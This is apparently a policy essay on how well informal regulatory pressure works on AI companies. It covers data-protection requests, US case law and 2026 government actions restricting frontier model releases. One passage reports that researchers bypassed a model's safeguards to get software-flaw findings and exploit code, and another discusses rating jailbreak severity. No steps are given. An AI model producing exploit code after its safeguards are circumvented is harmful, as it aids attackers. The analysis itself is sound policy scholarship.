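Public cases can greatly overstate how often informal pressure works if halts are more likely than refusals to become known. Suppose regulators ask 100 companies to stop and 20 do. If 90% of the halts and 10% of the refusals become public, there will be 18 known halts and 8 known refusals. The apparent success rate will be 18 ÷ 26, or 69%, when the true rate is 20%.

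Regulators have an obvious reason to announce their successes but may prefer not to reveal that a request failed, and a company that ignores a letter has little reason to mention it. The ICO says its engagement led to changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, including pauses in the use of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations. It does not say how many other companies it approached without result.

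The bias can also lead to an undercount of successes, because a company may drop an unfinished plan after one phone call and neither side may ever announce it. The DPC referred to such cases in its statement about private messages, but didn't name the companies or say how many there were. These unannounced halts probably involve early plans more often than live products, since users would notice if a popular chatbot disappeared.

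Even a complete list of requests and answers would not show how many halts the requests caused. If eight of the 20 companies in the example would have stopped anyway, because of a lawsuit or a security flaw, then the requests raised the share of companies that stopped by 12 percentage points, not 20. Microsoft's Recall is the clearest real example, because the researchers' findings could have delayed it without the ICO.

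Regulators also choose which companies to approach. If they write mainly to companies they expect to cooperate, their success rate is a poor guide to how a more stubborn company would respond. The rate will understate what they could achieve with other companies if they concentrate on the worst offenders.

### The ICO's eleven developers

The ICO's foundation model programme avoids part of this problem, because the number of companies at the start is public. Ten of the 11 developers made or promised changes, and the eleventh, xAI, left when the ICO opened a formal investigation into it.

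Ten out of 11 is 91%. The Wilson interval, a method that suits small samples, shows how much chance could affect such a figure. With s for the share that succeeded, n for the number of companies and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here s is 10/11 and n is 11, which gives

(0.909 + 0.175 ± 0.244) ÷ 1.349

or about 62% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula would give an impossible upper limit of 108%.

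The interval is calculated with xAI as a failure, although xAI may have agreed to some changes. Without xAI, the result is ten out of ten and the interval is 72% to 100%.

The calculation also assumes that the companies were a random sample and responded independently. However, the ICO chose them partly for their market share and the risks they posed, and they faced many of the same outside pressures, including the EU's AI Act. The interval is therefore not a basis for predicting how a small start-up would respond, or how the same ten companies would respond to a more expensive demand.

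The programme also measures modification, not halts, since no developer in it is known to have received a request to stop.

Some of the ten had only promised changes, and the ICO's audits show that organisations can leave much of the work unfinished after agreeing to act. The ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) records more than 1,200 audit recommendations over the year, 99% of which organisations accepted at least in part. In the last quarter, the ICO followed up on 359 accepted recommendations and found that organisations had completed 203 (57%) and were still working on the other 156. The ICO's headline figure was 100% because it counts work in progress as well as completed work.

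The ICO mostly audits organisations such as hospitals and police forces, so the 57% doesn't predict what AI developers will do. But it shows why "made or committed to make" is a weak measure of success. If the ICO published separate totals for changes made and changes promised, outsiders could see how much of the 91% was finished.

The modifications were also slow. The ICO set up the programme in 2025. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, it was still discussing the developers' written answers and expected to finish early in the financial year that began in April. It announced the results in October.

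### Speed and durability compared with formal enforcement

Informal pressure can work quickly, as when Meta stopped within a day of meeting the DPC. But emergency orders can be almost as fast. The Garante banned DeepSeek two days after sending its first questions.

Full investigations take much longer. William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report* records that the DPC issued 11 final inquiry decisions in 2024 and had 89 statutory inquiries open at year-end. At that pace, it would need about eight years to finish them, even if it opened no new ones. A request therefore saves the most time when the regulator has no emergency power or cannot easily justify using it, which is more often true of the FTC than of the Garante.

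Halts that followed informal pressure have often lasted months. Four of the seven have ended, after 30 days, about ten months, 304 days and 368 days, counting Meta's EU pause rather than its shorter UK one. All four companies returned with a changed version of the same product or plan. Character.AI's restriction was still in force in October 2026, X has announced no end to its halt, and the length of Meta's halt for teenagers is unknown.

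The Garante's emergency blocks were shorter than most of these pauses, at 28 days for ChatGPT and less than five months for Replika. A company whose live product is offline has more reason to hurry than one that has only postponed training, so the shorter blocks don't show that orders lose their effect sooner. The longest-lasting result was X's promise to the Irish High Court, which is permanent but covers only 12 weeks of posts.

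Companies can also postpone paying a fine by appealing it, and may end up paying nothing, as OpenAI did in Italy. The ICO issued £33.8 million in data protection fines in 2025/26, and £18.3 million (54%) of that was still under appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). An informal halt takes effect without waiting for a court, but the company can usually end it whenever it likes.

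### What regulators would have to publish

A register of approaches to AI companies could settle how often they comply. Each entry would need:

- the date and the tool
- whether the regulator asked for information, a change or a halt
- the company's answer, including a refusal or no reply
- the dates on which any halt began and ended
- any later order, court application or fine

The register would have to include failed requests, or it would repeat the bias in the public cases. Regulators could leave out the companies' names, at least at first, since calculating a success rate requires only the totals.

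UK law already requires the data protection regulator, the ICO, to publish an annual report on its regulatory action, including the nature and length of its investigations and the powers it used, according to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*. An informal request made before any investigation, and without any statutory power, might not appear in such a report. The ICO could report these requests as it already reports audits, with separate totals for those that companies accepted, rejected and completed.

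Even with perfect records, it would take years to measure precisely how often informal pressure ends in a halt. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 independent requests (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²), and the public cases since 2023 include only four known requests to stop. To collect enough cases in a reasonable time, several regulators would have to combine their records and use the same definition of a halt.

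To find out how many halts the requests caused, researchers would also need to know what similar companies did when nobody asked them to stop. A data protection regulator could use a cutoff, as Johnson did with OSHA's fines. It would score companies by risk, write to those above the cutoff, and compare them with companies just below it. There are too few large AI developers for this to work well, but it might work for the many smaller companies that build products on their models.

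## Secrecy, unequal treatment and the right to challenge

Better records would show how often informal pressure works, but not whether regulators should rely on it. When a company agrees to stop, no court checks the regulator's reasoning, and the public rarely sees what the regulator asked for.

### No decision to appeal

A company that receives an enforcement notice from the UK regulator can appeal to a tribunal, which can reconsider the facts. If the company instead complies with an informal request, it can only seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the regulator acted lawfully, not whether it made the right choice.

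UK courts can review official acts that are not legally binding. In *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court accepted that a court can find government guidance unlawful if it directs people to act unlawfully. A regulator's public statement that misstated data protection law might be open to challenge on similar grounds. A letter that only asks a company to wait is much harder to challenge, because the company was free to refuse. The claimant also needs the court's permission and must apply promptly, within three months at most. Meta resumed its UK plans 91 days after pausing them, so it would have had almost no time left to apply once it knew the outcome of the talks.

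The EU courts are stricter and review an act of an EU body only if it is meant to have binding legal effects. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued a binding decision that made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) change its planned sanctions against WhatsApp, and the DPC then fined the company €225 million. In *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that WhatsApp can challenge the EDPB's decision because it settled the EDPB's position and left the DPC no discretion.

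Meta had less success against a non-binding EDPB opinion on "consent or pay", the practice of making users either accept tracking or pay a fee. In *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v European Data Protection Board* (2025), the General Court of the European Union held that the opinion is an act nobody can challenge. Meta appealed that July, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025). The EDPB used the same procedure for its December 2024 opinion on AI models. By the General Court's reasoning, Meta could not have challenged that opinion either, even though its plans to train AI in the EU had been on hold pending the opinion.

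Barczentewicz argues in *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* that such guidance is non-binding only in theory and easily becomes "the law in action". The General Court, however, read the opinion as a call for careful consideration rather than a condemnation of what companies were doing.

National regulators such as the DPC answer to their own national courts. The GDPR guarantees companies a judicial remedy against a regulator's legally binding decisions, but this guarantee doesn't cover requests, because they aren't legally binding.

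The usual answer to this objection is that a company can get a decision by refusing the regulator's request. The regulator must then either drop the matter or use a power that the company can contest in court. A large developer that agrees to wait probably prefers waiting to a lawsuit.

This answer does not help the people whose data is at stake, because they took no part in the agreement. They can complain to the regulator, but the Court of Appeal held in *R (Delo) v Information Commissioner* (2023) that the ICO does not have to reach a firm conclusion on every complaint. A tribunal can make the regulator deal with a neglected complaint but cannot tell it what to conclude. Irish law treats an amicably resolved complaint as withdrawn, but only if the complainant agreed to the settlement.

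People can also bypass the regulator and sue the company. In May 2025 a German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta's training days before it was due to begin. The court refused, but it gave public reasons for its provisional view that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The DPC's talks with Meta had produced no ruling on that question.

### Persuasion and threats in US law

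In the United States, a company under pressure may have a constitutional argument. The First Amendment lets officials express opinions but forbids them to coerce private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) traces this distinction to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers then visited to check on them. The Supreme Court held that this was informal censorship. It also said that officials may consult a company if they genuinely want to help it comply with the law. Data protection regulators would describe most of their talks with AI developers this way.

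*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, was investigating insurance endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told one insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated breaches if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official may criticise a group forcefully but may not "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression", quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024).

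To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look mainly at four things:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the message mentioned adverse consequences

An FTC letter that warns an AI company of a possible lawsuit would score highly on most of these. But a threat is unconstitutional under *Vullo* only if its purpose is to punish or suppress speech. An agency that warns a company to stop deceiving consumers is threatening to enforce the law, which is its job. Justice Jackson similarly wrote in a separate opinion that, after finding coercion, courts must also ask how it violated someone's speech rights.

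How far *Vullo* applies therefore depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which US courts have not settled. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Pressure over a chatbot's political answers would resemble *Vullo* much more than a request to fix an age check or delay a training run would.

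The NRA gained little from its victory. In July 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. When she acted, no precedent clearly covered pressure over a business activity such as underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in February 2026, as SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* notes. Officials who pressure an AI company today would find this defence harder to use, because the NRA's victory in *Vullo* is now a precedent.

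*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), which the US Supreme Court decided four weeks after *Vullo*, concerned who may sue. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The court ruled six to three that none of them had standing, the right to bring the case. According to the ruling's official summary, they failed to show both that a particular official had pressured a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiffs' posts on it, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had begun doing so before the officials contacted them.

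Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concludes that informal government pressure may be practically impossible to challenge unless the companies sue. Users of AI products would face the same difficulty. A teenager who wanted Character.AI's open-ended chat back would have to separate the effect of the FTC's orders from that of the families' lawsuits. Even a court order against the FTC would not restore the chat, since the company could choose to keep the restriction.

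Companies that do sue also have trouble proving why the government acted. In February 2026 the US Department of War demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. Although these penalties were formal and the government wanted fewer limits on an AI system rather than a halt, the litigation is the closest test of *Vullo* in a dispute with an AI developer.

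Two courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found unlawful retaliation. The department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and called the company a risk only after their disagreement became public. The judge cited *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involved no protected speech. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

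A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without losing government work, and was penalised only when it refused the contract term. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that the two cases concern different statutes. That difference doesn't account for why the courts disagreed about motive. A developer that refuses a request and publicly criticises it may be unable to prove which of the two the government punished.

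Officials still need to be able to speak plainly. Alex Abdo argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo* that a government could not function effectively if it could not try to persuade. Companies also benefit, because if a regulator could never mention consequences in a letter, a company might first learn of the regulator's concerns from a lawsuit.

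### What the public can see

Outsiders can request a regulator's correspondence under freedom-of-information law, but they usually get little of it. In the email to LinkedIn that the ICO released, Steele made three requests, but the ICO redacted the first and the passage introducing it. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that this request concerned training on members' data.

The ICO redacted parts of the LinkedIn email on the grounds that disclosure could harm its regulatory work. Freedom-of-information law requires it to weigh that possible harm against the public interest. The law requires no such weighing for Meta's letters, which the ICO withheld as confidential. People who dispute a refusal must first complain to the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, because it also enforces freedom-of-information law. They can then go to a tribunal.

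Ireland's freedom-of-information law is more restrictive. It covers the DPC's general administration but not its dealings with companies, so the public can't use it to obtain the letters that led to the pauses at Google, Meta and X. US law also exempts from disclosure much of what companies give the FTC during an investigation. The public knows what the FTC asked OpenAI in 2023 only because the press obtained the demand.

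Regulators have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A company is more likely to show them an unfinished product or admit a security flaw if it expects them to keep the information confidential. This justifies withholding the company's documents, but not the regulator's own request. A regulator could publish what it asked for and what the company agreed to do without revealing trade secrets. The DPC already discloses what companies agreed to do when it lists the changes they have made.

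### Delay and unequal treatment

Arnal (2025) argues in *AI at Risk in the EU* that the way authorities apply the GDPR, rather than the law itself, holds back AI in Europe. She counts 27 national authorities, 16 more in the German states and three in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, so one law could be read in 46 different ways. She cites a European Commission report that found that authorities in three countries disagreed about the legal basis for using data in clinical trials. It also found that some authorities do not follow EDPB guidelines, which casts doubt on Barczentewicz's claim that the guidance works like law.

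Her main example is Meta's training plan, which resumed much sooner in the UK than in the EU. She attributes the EU delay to the wait for an EDPB opinion, which still left each authority to decide for itself. Her second example is DeepSeek, which Italy banned while France and Spain opened investigations. She expects start-ups to suffer most from this uncertainty because they cannot afford the lawyers that Meta can. She proposes letting the EDPB give specific, binding answers that national authorities must apply without variation.

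The comparison with the UK is weaker than it looks. LinkedIn's UK pause lasted longer than Meta's EU pause even though the ICO was the only regulator involved, so a single regulator does not guarantee speed. Arnal writes that the UK determined Meta could train its model, but she acknowledges elsewhere that the ICO gave no regulatory approval. The ICO was quick partly because it left the legal question open and let Meta go ahead at its own risk.

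Regulators reply that early talks stop companies from using data unlawfully. Meta's case does not prove this, because no authority had found the original plan unlawful. The regulators' best evidence is the DPC's intervention over private messages in late 2026, when several companies dropped plans that the DPC considered contrary to the GDPR. The DPC says this took several weeks of contact with the companies, and does not mention an EDPB opinion. LinkedIn's EU plan also became less intrusive without being halted. Early talks can therefore protect people without the long delay that Arnal criticises, at least when the lead authority is ready to take its own position.

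Her remedy would also address part of the complaint about appeals, because the WhatsApp ruling lets companies challenge a binding EDPB decision. But it might not bring certainty quickly. The DPC began investigating WhatsApp in December 2018, and in February 2026 the EU's highest court decided only that WhatsApp's challenge could go ahead.

Regulators can also treat competitors unequally when they make informal requests. Meta told the DPC about its plan in advance and had to wait, while Google and OpenAI, by Meta's account, had already trained on Europeans' data. A company may conclude that it is safer to explain itself to the regulator only after training. Regulators can reduce this unfairness by approaching a whole industry at once, as the ICO did with 11 foundation model developers.

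### Regulators that depend on cooperation

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the data protection regulator to "have regard to" the desirability of promoting innovation and competition where relevant, along with other matters such as public security and children's need for special protection. Slaughter and May call this a statutory duty to promote innovation, which is stronger than the Act's wording. The regulator's principal objective is still to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data. The duty does not oblige the regulator to tolerate an unlawful product, but it gives the regulator a respectable reason to choose a milder request, and a company could cite it when seeking judicial review of a harsh one.

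The deeper worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Informal pressure particularly risks this because a regulator that relies on companies for early notice and voluntary reports has a reason not to annoy them. It may then ask for little and report that nearly everyone complied. The ICO's results with ten AI developers are consistent with capture, since the published examples concern documents more than the training itself. But they are equally consistent with the ICO mainly wanting to correct poor explanations.

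Regulators have sometimes confronted companies. The ICO opened an investigation into xAI, and the DPC took X to court. In June 2025, the month the new Act became law, the ICO also announced closer scrutiny of AI, including models trained unlawfully.

Ayres and Braithwaite favoured starting with persuasion, but they saw the danger of regulatory capture and proposed tripartism to guard against it. Under tripartism, a public interest group would receive the information the regulator has, sit in on the negotiations and have the same right to sue as the regulator. In Meta's case, noyb could have read the letters and questioned the DPC's demands before the company resumed training. But companies would probably reveal less with a campaign group in the room, and the talks would take longer. A simpler check would be to publish the regulator's first request beside the final agreement, so that outsiders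 could see how much the regulator had conceded.

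## Government requests to frontier AI developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government began asking companies to hold back frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. These requests came from White House offices concerned with security, not from data protection or competition regulators, and the main worry was that the models would help hackers. They are still a test of informal pressure, because no law required the companies to agree and each had to guess what would follow a refusal. They also provide evidence about launches of new flagship models, which none of the regulators' few known requests for a halt concerned.

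### A voluntary framework

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and would work with the government to select those partners.

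A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days for this window, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The president ruled out using the framework to require licences or clearance, but he left every department's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

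### The export control order on Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could be prosecuted if it disobeyed. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both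 models off for everyone.

Commerce acted after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed no special danger because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

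In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the controls on how Anthropic reacted when the government raised concerns. If that is right, officials tried talking before they used a binding power, much as the enforcement pyramid recommends. Anthropic's account mentions verbal evidence of a possible flaw, but no earlier request to withdraw the models.

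### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's message was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company that it needs a licence to export a particular product. BIS had already sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia. Lawfare explains that the licence requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Lutnick's letter was formal enforcement, because Anthropic would have broken the law by giving a foreigner access without a licence. However, the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls such letters an informal tool.

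Commerce cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence users a factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreign national worldwide.

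Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the technology. Mayer Brown says BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

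Commerce could reply that a model's answers can carry its abilities abroad. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay counters that the rule on foreigners inside the United States does not cover ordinary software in the form that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

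Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the company had little left to gain from the suit. The order brought an immediate halt despite its doubtful legal basis, as the Italian order against ChatGPT had.

### What ended the order

Commerce removed the controls in stages. On 26 June, after 14 days, it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

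By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government took a model away from all its users over a weakness that its own experts considered minor, or at least tolerable. The order did lead Anthropic to fix that weakness in less than three weeks.

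Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain secret and that Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. No known statute or court ruling makes the promises binding in themselves. A formal order therefore ended in an arrangement that works like informal pressure, backed by a licence requirement that Commerce had recently imposed and could impose again.

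### The request to limit GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted a few trusted partners to have the model first and would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

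Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

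OpenAI agreed to the government's request. It opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies on 26 June and released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Holmberg reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) that the pause ended after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives. News reports said the White House had cleared the launch, but in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied giving a "green light", saying OpenAI had never needed one. This was legally correct. In practice, however, OpenAI had withheld the model from the public until officials were satisfied, and the government had made no decision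 that OpenAI could have challenged in court.

| | Order on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Made by | Commerce Department | Two White House offices |
| Legal force | Licence requirement | None |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Customers with access at first | None | About 20 approved companies |
| Length | 18 days, or 14 for some Mythos 5 users | 13 days |
| What ended it | New safeguard and promises to the government | Testing and talks |

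The two restrictions lasted about equally long, but Anthropic had to give up more. It had to withdraw a live product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while OpenAI only had to delay a launch and could still serve some customers. Like the request to OpenAI, the halts that European data protection regulators obtained by asking did not remove any live product.

### Whether the request depended on the order

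The timing suggests that it did, since Altman told staff about the request 12 days after the letter to Anthropic, on the same day he discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed that letter. The Information describes a "new normal" for AI companies after the government's showdown with Anthropic. Before June, a developer could reasonably have assumed that the government would not stop a launch. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

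The decision rule gives a rough idea of how much this could have mattered. Suppose OpenAI expected a two-week launch delay if it agreed, and an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's if it refused and the government issued an order. If each lost day does the same harm in both cases and reputation plays no part, OpenAI should agree only if it thinks an order is more than 78% likely (14 ÷ 18). If losing a live model is twice as harmful per day as delaying a launch, the threshold falls to 39%. Before 12 June, OpenAI would probably have put the chance well below either figure. On 24 June, it also did not know that Anthropic's shutdown would end within a week, and fear of a longer one would have lowered the threshold further.

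But OpenAI had reasons to agree even without the order. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the government on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Staged release was also already an accepted way to handle a model with strong hacking abilities, since Anthropic had limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners in April. Altman told staff that agreeing was the quickest route to a wide release, and CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) similarly reports that OpenAI saw the limits as a path to a public launch at a "strange moment" when no real federal rules existed.

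The order probably does more to explain why OpenAI accepted such a strict preview than why it held one at all. OpenAI might have staggered the launch without the order, but letting officials choose its customers was a much larger concession.

Officials understood that the order could serve as a threat. In July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. His answer makes it harder to call the framework voluntary, even though no company has to join it. HSF Kramer raises the same doubt about the review process, and Spencer Fane calls it coercive in practice.

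### How British testers lost and regained access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, though no law requires developers to give it access. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report of 24 September described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

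Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown software flaws might find them in US government systems, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. But AISI is a close ally's testing body, and the request delayed an independent check on the models' safety.

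A senior official told Politico that this had been US policy for every new frontier model, but that is difficult to confirm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that both the US government and AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, but does not say which tested them first.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the September request. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and limited it to some US organisations, and was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Anthropic had a particular reason to cooperate, because Commerce could reimpose the June controls if Anthropic broke its promises, one of which concerned future releases. The White House could expect Anthropic to remember the earlier order without being reminded. OpenAI's response is not public.

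AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That matches the time from Politico's report to 11 October. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before that report, so AISI may have lacked access to that model for longer.

The episode shows that voluntary access can fail even when a developer acts in good faith. Anthropic had let AISI test its models for some time and had publicly supported government testing, but it still put a request from its own government ahead of its arrangement with a foreign one. AISI could not insist because it has no legal power to obtain a model. The ICO, by contrast, can at least compel answers with an information notice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, even though it regained that access.

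Informal government requests can also work against safety testing. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which gave it time to examine the model before the public could use it, but its request that developers keep models from AISI left AISI with less time to examine them. Compliance therefore improves safety only when officials ask for something that makes the model safer.

### The testing framework and the US testing centre

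The executive order's 60-day deadline for designing the framework expired on 1 August. CBS News reported that the White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September. The framework should have been the obvious place to look for an explanation when Politico revealed the request about British testers two weeks later.

The government has a reason to keep the tests secret. If it published a list of hacking tasks, developers would know what to train for and attackers might learn what the NSA finds dangerous. This reason does not apply to the timetable, who makes the final decision or how a developer can object. Without knowing those rules, a company cannot tell whether a request for more time follows an agreed process or an official has made it up.

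The testing centre's independence matters for the same reason. Kessler told Congress that assessing frontier models was CAISI's job, not his own bureau's. CAISI's view of Anthropic's safeguards also seems to have helped end the June order. By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, revealed that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

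White House offices have asked developers to restrict models, so if the testers answer to the White House, a developer may suspect that a bad test result is political, especially a developer like Anthropic that has fought the government in court. The public would worry that testers might approve a model because the White House wanted it released. An informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a test result, however, and closer contact might help the government act faster.

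### What the companies want instead

OpenAI cooperated but criticized the process. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it wrote that government control of access should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a "repeatable process" for future releases. Fortune notes that OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

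Anthropic objected more strongly, though it accepted more government power in principle. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Its main technical argument was that no developer can yet make a model immune to all jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the government would have to stop nearly all new frontier models.

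With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would consider:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how easily an attacker could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first test, because weaker models could produce the same results. A government that used such a scale would at least have to explain why a flaw was serious enough to justify a halt. Developers could end up grading their own failures, so the scale would need testers who do not rely on the companies' claims.

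Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in predictable rules. A developer that knows how long a review will take can plan a launch around it, and a rule that applies to every developer does not drive one company's customers to a rival. For 18 days in June, Anthropic's customers could not use its best models but could still use OpenAI's. The later limits on GPT-5.6 reassured Anthropic that the government was no longer singling it out, but neither company could tell from them what would happen to the next model.

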